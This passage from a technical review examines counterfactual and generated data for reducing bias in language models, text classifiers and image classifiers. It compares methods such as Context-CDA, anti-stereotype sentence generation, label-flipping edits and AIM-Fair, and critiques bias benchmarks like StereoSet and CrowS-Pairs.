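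Karri and Mallireddy tested the method on short sentences about people in various occupations and measured the gap in accuracy between sentences about men and those about women.

| Training data | Overall accuracy | Men | Women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.7% | 98.6% | 91.3% | 7.2 points |
| With word swaps | 95.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% | 0.7 points |
| With LGSA | 99.1% | 98.1% | 100.0% | 1.9 points |

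The word swaps left the smallest gap, so the case for LGSA depends on its higher accuracy. But the task was to tell whether a sentence mentions "cash", which a simple word search could do. The classifier was a logistic regression on word frequencies, so it couldn't detect most of what makes a rewrite more natural.

The accuracies may not be comparable, because Karri and Mallireddy seem to have tested the classifiers on different sentences. If every test sentence is about a man or a woman, the figures in the first row imply that about 74% of them were about men, and those in the last row imply about 47%.

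Training on swapped text can make a language model worse at predicting ordinary language. Parihar and colleagues attribute this to the difference between the swapped text and the text the model first learned from. Their method, Context-CDA, uses rewriting to try to reduce that difference.

1. Swap the gendered words in a collection of news commentary.
2. Have a larger model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, rephrase each swapped sentence with more context.
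3. Measure the target model's uncertainty about each result, and discard the most uncertain 30%.
4. Fine-tune the target model on the rest.

The measure of uncertainty is semantic entropy. Parihar and colleagues sample several rephrasings of a sentence $\tilde x$, group those that mean the same into clusters $C_j$, and add up the probabilities within each cluster. Then

$$SE(\tilde x) \approx -\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_j \log p(C_j \mid \tilde x)$$

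where $|C|$ is the number of clusters. If all the rephrasings mean the same, the result is 0. If they fall into four equally likely meanings, it is log 4, or about 1.39. The filter is meant to remove sentences that are too ambiguous or complex for the smaller target model to learn from, though it may also remove useful complex ones.

The table shows the results for two older models, BERT and GPT-2. The language score, from StereoSet, measures how often the model prefers meaningful options. The ideal for the other two scores is 50.

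| Model | Training | StereoSet | Language score | CrowS-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | None | 59.95 | 79.87 | 58.01 |
| BERT | Word swaps | 58.55 | 68.41 | 54.96 |
| BERT | Context-CDA | 57.75 | 78.67 | 53.43 |
| GPT-2 | None | 63.17 | 77.46 | 51.52 |
| GPT-2 | Word swaps | 57.34 | 69.61 | 50.01 |
| GPT-2 | Context-CDA | 56.13 | 75.25 | 50.76 |

The main benefit of Context-CDA over word swaps is that it better preserves a model's language ability. Word swaps lowered BERT's language score by 11 points, while Context-CDA lowered it by only about 1. Context-CDA reduced bias only slightly more than word swaps did, and on CrowS-Pairs it left GPT-2 slightly further from 50. Parihar and colleagues also fine-tuned both models to predict occupations on Bias in Bios, where Context-CDA did about as well as word swaps, but no better, on the difference in true positive rates between men and women.

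The researchers chose the 30% cutoff by comparing results on the same benchmarks they report, which may make the method look slightly better than it is. They also didn't train a model on the news commentary without swaps, so some of the change in the scores could come from the extra training.

### Cleaner data without a consistently fairer model

Görge and colleagues did run that comparison. Their pipeline makes small edits to real sentences and uses language models mainly to decide which edits are acceptable.

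1. Find the sentences that mention a group, and remove those that express a strong stereotype.
2. Skip sentences that contain a year or a word such as "president" or "war", because a swap could falsify history.
3. Calculate how many mentions of the larger group have to change for the groups to be equal.
4. Choose replacement words. A language model picks the most natural one 80% of the time, and the rest are random, for variety.
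5. Have a language model check the new sentence for grammar and factual sense. Its instructions include a pregnant woman who becomes a pregnant man, as an example to reject.

The new sentence replaces the original, so the dataset doesn't double in size. To measure imbalance, Görge and colleagues take the difference between each group's share of the mentions and an equal share, add up these differences and halve the sum. Their 50 million tokens of web text, news and Wikipedia contain 235,461 female words and 592,243 male ones. Female words make up 28% of these, so the imbalance is 0.216 out of a maximum of 0.5.

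The pipeline was compared with a simple method that swapped words after checking only their part of speech. One person judged 100 sentences for each combination of attribute and method.

| Attribute | Method | Sentences changed | Imbalance before and after | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Plain swaps | 38% | 0.216 → 0.121 | 40% |
| Gender | Checked swaps | 16% | 0.216 → 0.080 | 77% |
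| Age | Plain swaps | 34% | 0.355 → 0.054 | 23% |
| Age | Checked swaps | 2% | 0.355 → 0.334 | 78% |
| Religion | Plain swaps | 30% | 0.409 → 0.217 | 6% |
| Religion | Checked swaps | 6% | 0.409 → 0.378 | 46% |

The checked swaps were more often correct for gender, age and religion. They also reduced the imbalance more for gender, but hardly reduced it for age and religion. Leaving a sentence unchanged also counts as correct if a swap would have spoiled it, so a method can score well on correctness by changing very little.

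Some bad swaps remained after checking. One news report described a teacher who lost her job at a Catholic school after her mother's obituary named the teacher's female partner. The checked version made it a Hindu school, which falsely attributes the event to a different religious community.

Görge and colleagues then fine-tuned three language models on the gender data. They compared each with its original version and with a version fine-tuned on unchanged text. They also had the models complete sentences such as "The nurse is a" and "The engineer is a" for ten jobs stereotyped as female and ten stereotyped as male. These are the results for the largest model, Llama 3.1 8B. The last two columns give the female share of gendered words, converted from the paper's imbalance scores.

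| Training text | CrowS-Pairs | Female share, "female" jobs | Female share, "male" jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.1 | 71% | 21% |
| Unchanged | 60.3 | 60% | 20% |
| Plain swaps | 63.1 | 85% | 64% |
| Checked swaps | 62.5 | 74% | 47% |

Both kinds of swaps seem to reduce bias on CrowS-Pairs compared with the original model, but fine-tuning on unchanged text reduced it more. Among the smaller models, checked swaps did better than unchanged text on CrowS-Pairs for Llama 3.2 1B but worse for Qwen3 0.6B. Comparing a method only with the original model can therefore make an effect of ordinary fine-tuning look like an effect of the swaps. It can also make the swaps look responsible for lost accuracy. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fell from 60.0% to 54.6% with checked swaps, but to 53.6% with unchanged text.

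The effect is clearer in the completions. Checked swaps raised the female share for jobs like engineer from 21% to 47%, while unchanged text made almost no difference. For jobs like nurse, however, the swaps moved the model further from equality than unchanged text did, probably because they went in only one direction. Men were the larger group, so the swaps turned male engineers into female engineers but never turned female nurses into male nurses. Swapping in both directions would add male nurses but make the dataset larger.

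This experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the swaps, because the pipeline had also removed 13,452 stereotyped sentences. The training set was also small, at 18.7 million tokens, which Görge and colleagues suggest may be too little to override what a model learned from far more text in its original training.

### What StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs measure

Another possible reason for the mixed results is that the benchmarks are poor measures of bias. To compare two sentences with a model like BERT, which predicts hidden words, CrowS-Pairs hides one word at a time and adds up the log-probabilities:

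$$\text{PLL}(s) = \sum_i \log P(w_i \mid \text{the rest of } s)$$

In the percentage score, a tiny difference between the two totals counts as much as a large one.

Many of the sentences are flawed. Blodgett and colleagues (2021) documented 22 kinds of problem in the two benchmarks, and Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, found many examples among the gender items. One StereoSet item contrasts a "young" grandfather with an "old" one, which is about age. Another offers "caring" and "hate" to describe someone's mother, though "hate" is ungrammatical there. A CrowS-Pairs item compares women with house burglars. Nangia and colleagues had crowd workers check samples of both benchmarks, and they validated 80% of the CrowS-Pairs examples and 62% of those from StereoSet.

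StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs also rank models differently. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar scored a range of models, including some trained with CDA, on the gender items in each benchmark. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.325 and not statistically significant. Correcting or removing faulty items raised it to 0.447. StereoSet concentrates on personality traits and CrowS-Pairs on behaviour, and when they also balanced the kinds of stereotype in each benchmark, the correlation reached 0.667. So the rankings differ partly because of faulty items and partly because the benchmarks cover different aspects of gender stereotypes.

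Whether a method appears to reduce bias can depend on the benchmark. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning*, fine-tuned Llama3-8B on StereoSet's anti-stereotyped sentences. They call this CDA, although it involves no word swaps. The model's gender score on StereoSet fell from 75.29 to 69.05, which still indicates strong stereotyping. On CrowS-Pairs it fell from 60.31 to 40.08, which indicates a preference in the opposite direction.

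A good score can also hide a broken model. Parihar and colleagues include a BERT model treated with INLP, a method that removes gender information from a model's internal representations. Its StereoSet score is 49.16, almost ideal, but its language score is 50.25, about what random choices would give. StereoSet has a combined score to catch such cases:

$$\text{ICAT} = \text{language score} \times \frac{\min(SS,\ 100 - SS)}{50}$$

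where $SS$ is the stereotype score. This gives the INLP model 49.4 and the untreated BERT 64.0.

Researchers keep using the benchmarks partly because other researchers do. *RobustDebias* (2026) acknowledges that CrowS-Pairs is noisy but includes it because it is widely used. Sharing a benchmark makes results easier to compare across papers, but no more valid.

### Do better scores predict fairer decisions?

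The evidence that such scores predict bias in practical tasks is weak. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) fine-tuned five language models on Bias in Bios and compared their bias on that dataset with several measures of bias in the models themselves. Some of these measures correlated strongly with bias on the dataset, but CrowS-Pairs correlated less strongly.

Earlier work on WEAT reached a similar conclusion. WEAT measures how close a model's representations of group words are to those of words like "career" or "family". *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) compared WEAT with measures such as Equality of Opportunity across several tasks and languages. It found positive correlations only in very restricted settings, and in many cases the correlation was negative or absent.

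One reply is that those comparisons measured different biases. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with WEAT word lists drawn from the tasks. The correlations were then moderate to high for coreference, but close to zero for detecting hate speech. Even when the WEAT score was zero, the coreference system's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, still differed by about 0.1 between the stereotyped and anti-stereotyped cases.

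The choice of test sentences matters too. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) examined a measure that had correlated strongly with bias in a task when both used the same dataset. The correlation disappeared ($r^2 = 0.025$) when the measure used a different dataset from the task. A general benchmark such as StereoSet also uses a different dataset, because its sentences don't come from the developer's task.

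Researchers can also use the swap to test hiring decisions directly, rather than as training data. They give a model two resumes that differ only in the applicant's group and compare the outcomes. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) does this with 24,024 pairs of Black and White applicants per model. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026), models forced to choose between equally qualified candidates picked women more often than men and Black candidates more often than White ones. This result would be hard to predict from a preference for stereotyped sentences, although the studies cover different models.

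Averages can also hide erratic treatment of individuals. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) created 80 versions of each resume with different Indian names and found no significant association between surname category and score. Yet for one senior legal position, the model Nemotron gave "Sneha Yadav" 78 points and "Sneha Jha" 55, although both had initially scored 88.

Bias can also enter before the decision. In a simulation in *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI* (2024), one model summarised resumes and another chose whom to interview. The gap between the highest and lowest group interview rates was 5.2 percentage points when the first model saw the applicants' names, and 2 points when only the second model saw them. Most of the gap therefore came from how the first model worded its summaries, which a test of sentence preferences isn't designed to detect.

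### When groups are not interchangeable

CDA treats people from different groups as interchangeable even when they aren't. A gap in a woman's career may be due to maternity leave, which would not explain the same gap in a man's career. A report about prejudice against Muslims may become false if "Muslims" is changed to "Christians". A model trained on such copies could learn to ignore differences that matter.

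CDA only requires the correct label to stay the same after the swap. A surgeon is still a surgeon if "he" becomes "she", even though men's and women's careers may differ in other ways. CDA is unsuitable if the label records whether a text describes discrimination against a minority, because the swap can make that label wrong.

Text used to train a language model has no separate label, so the new sentence only has to be plausible. Görge and colleagues point out that gendered words are often incidental, as in "The engineer said she would review the code". People rarely mention someone's age or religion unless it is relevant, which helps explain why only 6% of the plain swaps for religion were correct. The reply is therefore strong for much text about gender and weak for religion and age. Skipping the sentences where the group matters avoids most false statements but leaves nearly all of the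 imbalance.

Letting a language model adapt the context makes the copies more plausible, but it can undo the benefit of the swap, because the counts for women and men are equal only if the other wording $z$ stays the same. Replacing the wedding dress with a tie is harmless for a classifier that predicts occupations, since neither is much evidence of a person's job. A rewrite that also replaces netball with football, or research prizes with praise for kindness, would make those details indicate gender again. The prompt's writer has to decide which details may change with the group, and for a hiring model, anything relevant to the applicant's qualifications has to stay the same.

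## Text written to contradict a stereotype or to reverse a label

A generator can write text with a new meaning, as well as swap "he" for "she" in existing text. Some researchers generate sentences that contradict stereotypes, then train a language model on them to weaken its stereotyped associations. Others use a generator to edit labelled examples, such as sexist posts, until the correct label changes. They hope a classifier trained on the edited posts will learn what makes a post sexist and stop treating every mention of women as a sign of sexism.

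### Sentences written against a stereotype

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2024), in *ChatGPT Based Data Augmentation for Improved Parameter-Efficient Debiasing of LLMs*, tried three ways of getting such sentences from ChatGPT. Targeted prompting needs someone to name the bias first:

1. Choose a kind of bias, such as racial bias.
2. Give ChatGPT a few terms for the groups concerned and have it list more.
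3. Have it write sentences that link one of these terms to an attribute that goes against the stereotype, with varied wording and complexity.
4. Record the group term and the attribute with each sentence.

General prompting skips the first two steps and leaves the choice of groups and stereotypes to ChatGPT. Loss-guided prompting adapts the sentences to the target model. The researchers measured how badly the target model predicted each sentence, showed ChatGPT the 50 best-predicted and 50 worst-predicted sentences with their scores, and had it write more like the best-predicted ones. They did this because ChatGPT's sentences were harming BERT's language ability.

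Each training set had only 500 sentences. The researchers used adapter tuning, which inserts small new layers into a model and trains only those. Both models learned to predict the attribute from the rest of the sentence. For GPT-2, the researchers reordered each sentence so that the attribute came last, and for BERT they hid the attribute. Training on "The woman was remarkably stoic" makes "stoic" more probable in a sentence about a woman.

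They compared the results with earlier work that had applied counterfactual swaps to a fifth of English Wikipedia. Training in that earlier work took about 60 times as long. These are GPT-2's racial bias scores, all with adapter tuning. The ideal for the first two is 50.

| Training data | CrowS-Pairs | StereoSet | Language score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.69 | 58.90 | 91.01 |
| Wikipedia with swaps | 61.28 | 57.77 | 89.01 |
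| Targeted sentences | 55.04 | 47.35 | 89.93 |
| General sentences | 58.79 | 53.41 | 88.74 |

The targeted sentences moved both stereotype scores much further than Wikipedia did and reduced language ability less. However, these figures are averages over three generated datasets, and the CrowS-Pairs result had a standard deviation of 3.63 points, nearly as large as the improvement.

GPT-2's best results were for race. For gender, the targeted sentences did slightly better than Wikipedia text on StereoSet and slightly worse on CrowS-Pairs. With BERT, Wikipedia text did better on both, and the targeted sentences lowered the language score from 84.17 to 79.20. Loss-guided prompting raised the language score to 82.00 and improved both stereotype scores, but the stereotype scores were still worse than with Wikipedia text.

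The researchers also tested the gender-trained GPT-2 on a newer set of sentences. Its stereotype score for gender and professions fell from 73.75 to 64.46, but its score for professions and maths or the arts rose from 57.14 to 64.18.

### Overcorrection

GPT-2's StereoSet score fell from 58.90 to 47.35, where 50 is neutral, so the model now slightly favoured the anti-stereotype. It was still closer to neutral than before, at 2.65 points away instead of 8.90. Han and colleagues report a 19.61% reduction in bias because they divide the drop by the original score. By that formula, a score of 40 would count as a 32% reduction, even though it is further from neutral than 58.90.

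Overcorrection is a natural result of this kind of training. Suppose that a sentence has two possible endings, and that a share $q$ of the training examples use the anti-stereotyped one. If the model gives that ending a probability of $p$, its average loss is

$$L(p) = -q\log p - (1-q)\log(1-p)$$

which is smallest when $p = q$. Counterfactual pairs set $q$ to one half, so the best the model can do is to have no preference. If every example is anti-stereotyped, $q$ is 1, and more training keeps pushing the model towards the anti-stereotype. Where it ends up depends on the learning rate and the amount of data. Han and colleagues settled on 500 sentences after trying several sizes.

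Human-written sentences have the same effect. When Liu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on StereoSet's anti-stereotyped sentences, its overall stereotype score on held-out items fell from 65.19 to 47.56. Their own method trains a model to forget stereotyped sentences and retain anti-stereotyped ones, and swaps the two sets for any bias type whose score drops below 50. With this method, Mistral scored 49.92. A good stereotype score is expected because the method uses that score to guide training, but the model's CrowS-Pairs scores for gender, race and religion were also within three points of 50.

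A small overshoot may not matter much. In a small model whose score fell from 58.16 to 46.22, *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* (2026) describes the shift towards anti-stereotyped predictions as beneficial, since the new score is closer to the ideal of 50. Larger reversals can cause mistakes. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) used anti-stereotyped prompts, without any training, on a task where the model must work out whom a sentence refers to. In one model, accuracy rose from 97.0% to 99.5% when the right answer went against the stereotype, but fell from 99.0% to 83.3% when the right answer fitted it. The measured bias nearly tripled, from 9.88 to 28.96. We would expect these results if the model had started to guess against the stereotype instead of using the information in the sentence.

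A model can also overcorrect on average and still keep its stereotypes, as Gadhia and colleagues found with OLMo 3. The benchmarks have well-documented flaws and can give conflicting results on whether a model has overcorrected. For example, the GPT-2 model that scored 47.35 on StereoSet still scored as biased toward stereotypes on CrowS-Pairs.

### What the sentences contradict

Several of the 15 example sentences Han and colleagues print don't contradict any common stereotype. One praises the Scottish community as "a beacon of innovation", but Scots don't have a reputation for lacking ideas. Another says that Confucianism values family ties and respect for elders, which is how people usually see it. A third links Chinese philosophers with the word "enigmatic", which is close to an old stereotype about Chinese people. A sentence calling men "the primary gossipers" contradicts a stereotype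 about women by making the same generalisation about men. Other examples fit the purpose better, such as a nurturing father and a male nurse whose colleagues praise his sensitivity.

If sentences like these lowered the scores, they may not have done so by contradicting stereotypes. None of the three examples about race clearly contradicts a common stereotype, yet GPT-2's StereoSet score changed most for race. Perhaps any praise for a named group makes favourable words more likely in sentences about that group.

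Another possible explanation is that some of the change comes from the extra training itself. LLaMA-3B's CrowS-Pairs score for religion fell from 75.24 to 63.81 after training on general sentences but only to 73.02 after training on sentences about religion, although the general sentences shared just 3.7% of their group terms with StereoSet's religion items. The earlier experiment with news and web text also showed that fine-tuning on unchanged text can lower a stereotype score. Han and colleagues' comparisons don't include training on 500 ordinary sentences, so they can't separate these explanations.

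A designer can make the sentences easier to check by having the generator write the stereotype first. *AfriStereo* (2025) does this for Nigeria, Kenya and Senegal. Each generated entry names a group, an attribute, a negative stereotype and a positive alternative. One entry might pair a belief that Fulani herders are aggressive with a description of them as patient caretakers of the land. A local reader can then judge whether anyone holds the stereotype. Automatic checking is harder because models often mistake anti-stereotypes for stereotypes or neutral sentences, according to *StereoDetect* (2025). The paper's best fine-tuned model did much better, with an F1 score of about 0.90 on anti-stereotypes.

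### Later tests on newer models

GPT-2 and BERT were already old models in 2024, and the method has done worse on newer ones. In *Acmite*, Lan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reran it for gender bias on three newer models.

| Model | CrowS-Pairs | StereoSet |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 59.06 → 59.38 | 67.45 → 68.32 |
| Qwen3-4B | 57.50 → 58.75 | 67.54 → 68.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.44 → 64.69 | 70.68 → 74.35 |

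All six scores got worse, though most of the changes are tiny. Lan and colleagues used the method as a baseline for their own, so they had less reason to tune it carefully. Still, the large improvements seen in GPT-2 did not appear here.

Training on human-written anti-stereotypes hasn't done much better. In *BiasFreeBench*, Xu, He and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned six chat models on replies from StereoSet, such as one that describes a physicist as a young woman. They then tested the models on questions from BBQ, a question-answering bias test, that can't be settled from the facts given, such as whether a jogger or a wheelchair user is the productive one. The share of answers that avoided the stereotype barely changed in three models and fell by 3 to 10 percentage points in the other three. But in open-ended conversations, the share of unbiased replies rose in five of the six models.

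The BBQ score does not penalize overcorrection. It counts "the wheelchair user" as an unbiased answer, although the correct answer is that nobody can tell. A model could replace every "can't tell" with an anti-stereotyped guess and keep the same score. Xu and colleagues also trained the models on pairs of replies, rewarding the anti-stereotyped reply over the stereotyped one, and this improved the BBQ score of four of the six models.

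*Debias It Yourself* (Raj, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest recent counterpart to Han and colleagues' experiment. It also uses 500 examples, but a newer model, Llama-3.3-70B, wrote the unbiased side of each. Every example starts with a biased statement and applies one of five techniques that psychologists have used to reduce prejudice in people. In counter-stereotypical imaging, the response points out the stereotype and describes, in concrete detail, a person who defies it. This avoids the problem of sentences that contradict no specific stereotype.

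Training on these examples reduced bias only modestly, and less consistently than having the model apply the same steps to revise its own answers. The five techniques performed about equally well in tests on Llama 3.1 8B. One focuses on a person's individual traits and another on their point of view, so contradicting the stereotype doesn't seem essential.

Two other methods train the model toward a neutral target, which should limit overcorrection. In *Bridging the Fairness Gap*, Yu, Guo and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5 write sentences that combine a gendered word with a neutral one such as "boss", then write the same sentences for the other gender. They discarded sentences that didn't suit the target model and trained it to treat both versions as equally close to the neutral words. BERT's StereoSet score fell from 60.28 to 55.34 and its CrowS-Pairs score from 57.25 to 50.43, while its language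 score rose slightly. Loss-guided sentences, starting from the same scores, reached only 59.55 and 53.44 and lowered the language score. But the gains kept growing up to about 90,000 sentences, so this method lacks the earlier one's main advantage, a tiny dataset.

Lan and colleagues pair each stereotype with a fair reference. For the stereotype that women lack technical competence, the reference says that technical competence depends on individual skills. One part of the training loss compares the model's predictions after it reads each of the two:

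$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_{\text{stereotype}} \,\|\, p_{\text{fair}}\big)$$

This divergence is zero when the predictions are identical, so training does not reward the model for going further and favoring the opposite stereotype. On Phi-4-mini, the method lowered CrowS-Pairs from 59.06 to 55.63 and StereoSet from 67.45 to 64.39. On Qwen3-4B, the changes were about one point or less. These models all still score well above 50, so overcorrection is hardly a problem for them.

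### Edits that reverse the label

Classifiers that detect sexism or hate speech can learn to rely on words that are harmless in themselves. If 60 of the 100 training posts that contain the word "women" are sexist, for example, a classifier can learn to treat the word as evidence of sexism. Developers can add a copy of each sexist post, edited just enough to make it harmless while keeping the word "women". With these copies, called label-flipping counterfactuals, only 60 of the 160 posts containing the word are sexist, and the classifier has to rely on whatever differs between each sexist post and its edited copy.

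*People Make Better Edits* (Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues, 2023) compared human edits with edits by ChatGPT, the smaller open model Flan-T5, and Polyjuice, a version of GPT-2 trained to write counterfactuals. One original post read "I do not like female engineering teachers". ChatGPT changed it to express no preference between female and male teachers, while Polyjuice produced "female managers teachers", which is ungrammatical and still harmful.

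The researchers trained each classifier on the same amount of data. Edited posts made up half of the data for hate speech and a quarter for sexism. When the classifiers were tested on several datasets from other sources, human edits gave the best results for hate speech, while a mixture of human and automatic edits worked best for sexism. ChatGPT's edits were the most useful automatic ones, and those from Flan-T5 and Polyjuice did poorly. The benefit was limited to data from other sources, and human edits lowered performance on posts from the same source as the training data.

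### Edits that fail to change the label

The main weakness of the automatic edits was that many left the true label unchanged. The researchers had treated every edit as successful, as in a fully automatic pipeline. Two of them then checked 100 edits per generator for each task and found that 57% had failed for sexism and 70% for hate speech. ChatGPT failed in 14% and 42% of cases, respectively, which means that Flan-T5 and Polyjuice failed about four times out of five.

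Flan-T5, for instance, turned "Men are more willing to take risks than women" into a claim that men are less willing, and the new sentence entered the training data labelled as non-sexist. Training on it teaches a classifier to accept generalisations about the sexes. If ChatGPT's failure rates hold for all its edits, about 21% of the labels in its hate speech training set were wrong, compared with 3.5% for sexism. This may be partly why its edits came closer to human edits for sexism than for hate speech.

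Refusals caused a smaller problem. ChatGPT left 80 of the 5,759 harmless posts without a hateful version, while Polyjuice, which often returned nothing, left 2,378. But some of ChatGPT's refusals got past the filter, so the training data included statements about the importance of kindness and respect that were labelled as hate speech.

ChatGPT also made larger changes than the method calls for. In the sexism data, its edits changed 11.6 words on average, compared with 2.4 for human edits. When half the sentence is different, the classifier can't learn which change reversed the label.

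Sen and colleagues found that a trained classifier could help locate the failures. They compared how well it predicted an example's label with and without the text. If the text makes the assigned label harder to predict, the label is often wrong. The sentence about men taking fewer risks had one of the worst scores. People could use this check to decide which edits to review first.

Text from more recent generators still needs checking. *Truth or Twist?* (2025) tested models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families on news topics, sentiment and logical inference. Llama 3 70B wrote the most useful training examples for news topics. The much smaller Qwen2.5 7B did best for sentiment but worst for inference, so a developer can't simply choose the largest model. *iFlip* (2026) uses feedback to revise each edit repeatedly to get the label to change. Feedback written by a language model adds substantially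 to the computing time. When a model judges whether the label has changed, its errors pass into the data. This risk is greater for hate speech than for news topics because people often disagree about what counts as hateful.

### False alarms about harmless posts

Even correct edits can make a classifier less fair. In the example with 60 sexist posts, suppose the edits remove the word "women" instead of keeping it. Of the posts containing the word, 60% are still sexist, and the word now distinguishes each sexist post from its harmless copy. The training data therefore link the word to sexism more strongly than before, and the classifier can learn that link.

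In *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022) measured this effect with human-written edits. They trained BERT classifiers with and without the edits, then tested them on tweets containing gendered words or names of social groups.

| Task | Training data | Harmless posts flagged | Harmful posts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexism | Original | 16% | 64% |
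| Sexism | With edits | 37% | 33% |
| Hate speech | Original | 36% | 44% |
| Hate speech | With edits | 43% | 24% |

The classifiers trained on edited posts missed far fewer harmful posts and had better overall scores. But they also flagged more harmless posts, which is a bigger problem when few posts are sexist. About half of the sexism test set is sexist. If only 200 of 10,000 posts were sexist, then at the same rates these classifiers would catch 62 more sexist posts and wrongly flag about 2,060 more harmless ones. Many of the wrongly flagged posts could come from people describing abuse they have received.

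Part of the increase could come from the classifier flagging more text of every kind, which a higher cutoff would correct. But the type of edit also mattered. On HateCheck, a set of test cases written to expose such errors, edits that changed gendered words or group names led to the most false alarms. Mixing them with other edits, such as adding "not", reduced the false alarms for hate speech without lowering the overall score.

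In one clear exception to the general pattern, the full set of edits cut the hate speech classifier's false alarms on the same test from 24% to 8%. The posts it no longer flagged included expressions of affection for Muslims. The sexism classifier's false alarms on this test rose from 32% to 49%.

Automatic edits may be riskier, because ChatGPT removed group names from hate speech more often than human editors did. Some newer prompts could encourage these removals. *SALAD* (2025) uses a language model to turn sexist sentences into non-sexist ones and vice versa, and its prompt points the model to the kinds of words that most affect the label. If those include the words for women, the model will tend to edit them. A prompt could instead require the model to keep the group's name, as ChatGPT did when it rewrote the sentence about female engineering teachers.

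## Generated images and patient records for under-represented groups

Swapping words can turn a male surgeon's biography into a female surgeon's, but no such simple edit turns a photograph of a blond woman into one of a blond man. Developers who lack pictures of a group can generate them with a text-to-image model. Many researchers use Stable Diffusion, an open model. Its text encoder converts the prompt into numbers. A denoising network then starts from random noise and removes some of it at each step, guided by those numbers, and a decoder turns the result into a picture. Because the prompt specifies both the group and the outcome, developers can generate the same number of pictures for each combination, and every picture comes already labeled with both.

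The labels are correct only if the model generates what the prompt describes. The images must also be realistic enough that a classifier trained on them also works on real photographs.

### Synthetic style as a shortcut

Generated pictures differ from photographs in texture, lighting, background and pose, and a neural network can detect differences that people overlook. This kind of generator error is particularly harmful when the synthetic pictures all go into certain cells. Suppose a set of real photographs has 1,000 smiling women, 1,000 unsmiling men, 100 smiling men and 100 unsmiling women. A developer adds 900 generated pictures to each of the two small cells, so that all four contain 1,000. A classifier could then learn to label women as smiling and men as unsmiling in photographs, and to do the reverse in generated pictures. This rule ignores the person's mouth but is right for 95%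 of the 4,000 training pictures. On new photographs with equal numbers in each cell, it is right half the time.

In *AIM-Fair*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried this kind of balancing on CelebA, a collection of over 200,000 celebrity photographs. They drew 20,000 training photographs, 90% of which fitted a link between smiling and being a woman, while the rest went against it. A classifier trained on the photographs alone correctly classified 95% of smiling women but only 72% of smiling men. Balancing the cells with synthetic faces raised the figure for smiling men to just 75%, and mixing in a separate, balanced synthetic set raised it to 74%. Zhao and colleagues attribute the weak results to the gap between real and synthetic images. The shortcut in the invented example would produce the same pattern, but they didn't test whether the classifier had learned to tell real images from synthetic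 ones.

Training only on balanced synthetic faces rules out this shortcut, because the training set has no photographs to distinguish them from. The classifier then labeled 79% of smiling men correctly, but its overall accuracy on photographs fell from 89.7% to 86.0%.

### Varied prompts and selective updates

The AIM-Fair method reduces the gap partly through better prompts. A plain prompt for a portrait of a smiling man tends to produce similar faces, possibly with a stereotyped age or hairstyle. Zhao and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 write prompts that vary facial features, hair, eyes and head angle.

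The variety made a large difference to classifiers trained only on synthetic faces. With one plain prompt, worst-group accuracy was 43.3%. It rose to 69.7% with 25 of GPT-4's prompts, 72.2% with 50, and 78.5% with 50 that also varied the head pose. The equalized-odds gap fell from 34.2 percentage points to 5.1 with 50 prompts, but varying the head pose raised it again to 7.9. (The gaps in these results match the larger of two differences between men and women, one in accuracy on smiling faces and one in accuracy on unsmiling faces.)

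The other part of the method limits what the classifier can learn from the synthetic style.

1. Train a classifier on the biased photographs.
2. Generate two sets of faces, one with the same imbalance as the photographs and one balanced.
3. For each block of the classifier's parameters, calculate the gradient $g$, which gives the direction and size of the change that training would make. Do this for the photographs and for both synthetic sets.
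4. Compare the gradients:

$$\Delta_1 = |g_{\text{real}} - g_{\text{synthetic, biased}}| \qquad \Delta_2 = |g_{\text{synthetic, biased}} - g_{\text{synthetic, balanced}}|$$

5. Select the parameters with a small $\Delta_1$ and a large $\Delta_2$, and fine-tune only those on the balanced synthetic faces.

The two datasets in $\Delta_1$ have the same imbalance but different styles, so a large value points to parameters that respond to style. In $\Delta_2$, the datasets share a style but differ in balance, so a large value points to parameters that respond to group differences.

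The table compares AIM-Fair with full fine-tuning, which updates every parameter on the same balanced faces. The third task uses UTKFace, another collection of face photographs. The figures are averages over ten runs.

| Task and groups | Training | Accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Equalized-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling, men and women | Photographs only | 89.7% | 71.5% | 23.8 |
| | Full fine-tuning | 88.8% | 82.7% | 6.8 |
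| | AIM-Fair | 89.0% | 84.2% | 6.1 |
| Smiling, younger and older | Photographs only | 90.2% | 78.7% | 17.4 |
| | Full fine-tuning | 87.9% | 86.0% | 4.4 |
| | AIM-Fair | 90.2% | 87.8% | 5.4 |
| Gender, white and non-white | Photographs only | 88.9% | 79.6% | 16.6 |
| | Full fine-tuning | 87.9% | 83.0% | 5.4 |
| | AIM-Fair | 88.3% | 84.3% | 4.8 |

Fine-tuning on balanced faces accounts for most of the improvement over the original classifier. Selecting which parameters to fine-tune adds one or two points of worst-group accuracy and recovers some or all of the lost overall accuracy. For younger and older people, however, AIM-Fair left a larger equalized-odds gap than full fine-tuning. In the best setting, each of the two rankings kept about 88% of the parameters, so the selection is also fairly loose.

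AIM-Fair can be used when nobody has recorded which groups the people in the training photographs belong to. But the developer has to estimate how imbalanced the photographs are to build the biased synthetic set. When Zhao and colleagues made that set less imbalanced than the photographs, worst-group accuracy stayed above that of full fine-tuning, but the equalized-odds gap rose to between 7.3 and 8.8 points, worse than the 6.8 points for full fine-tuning.

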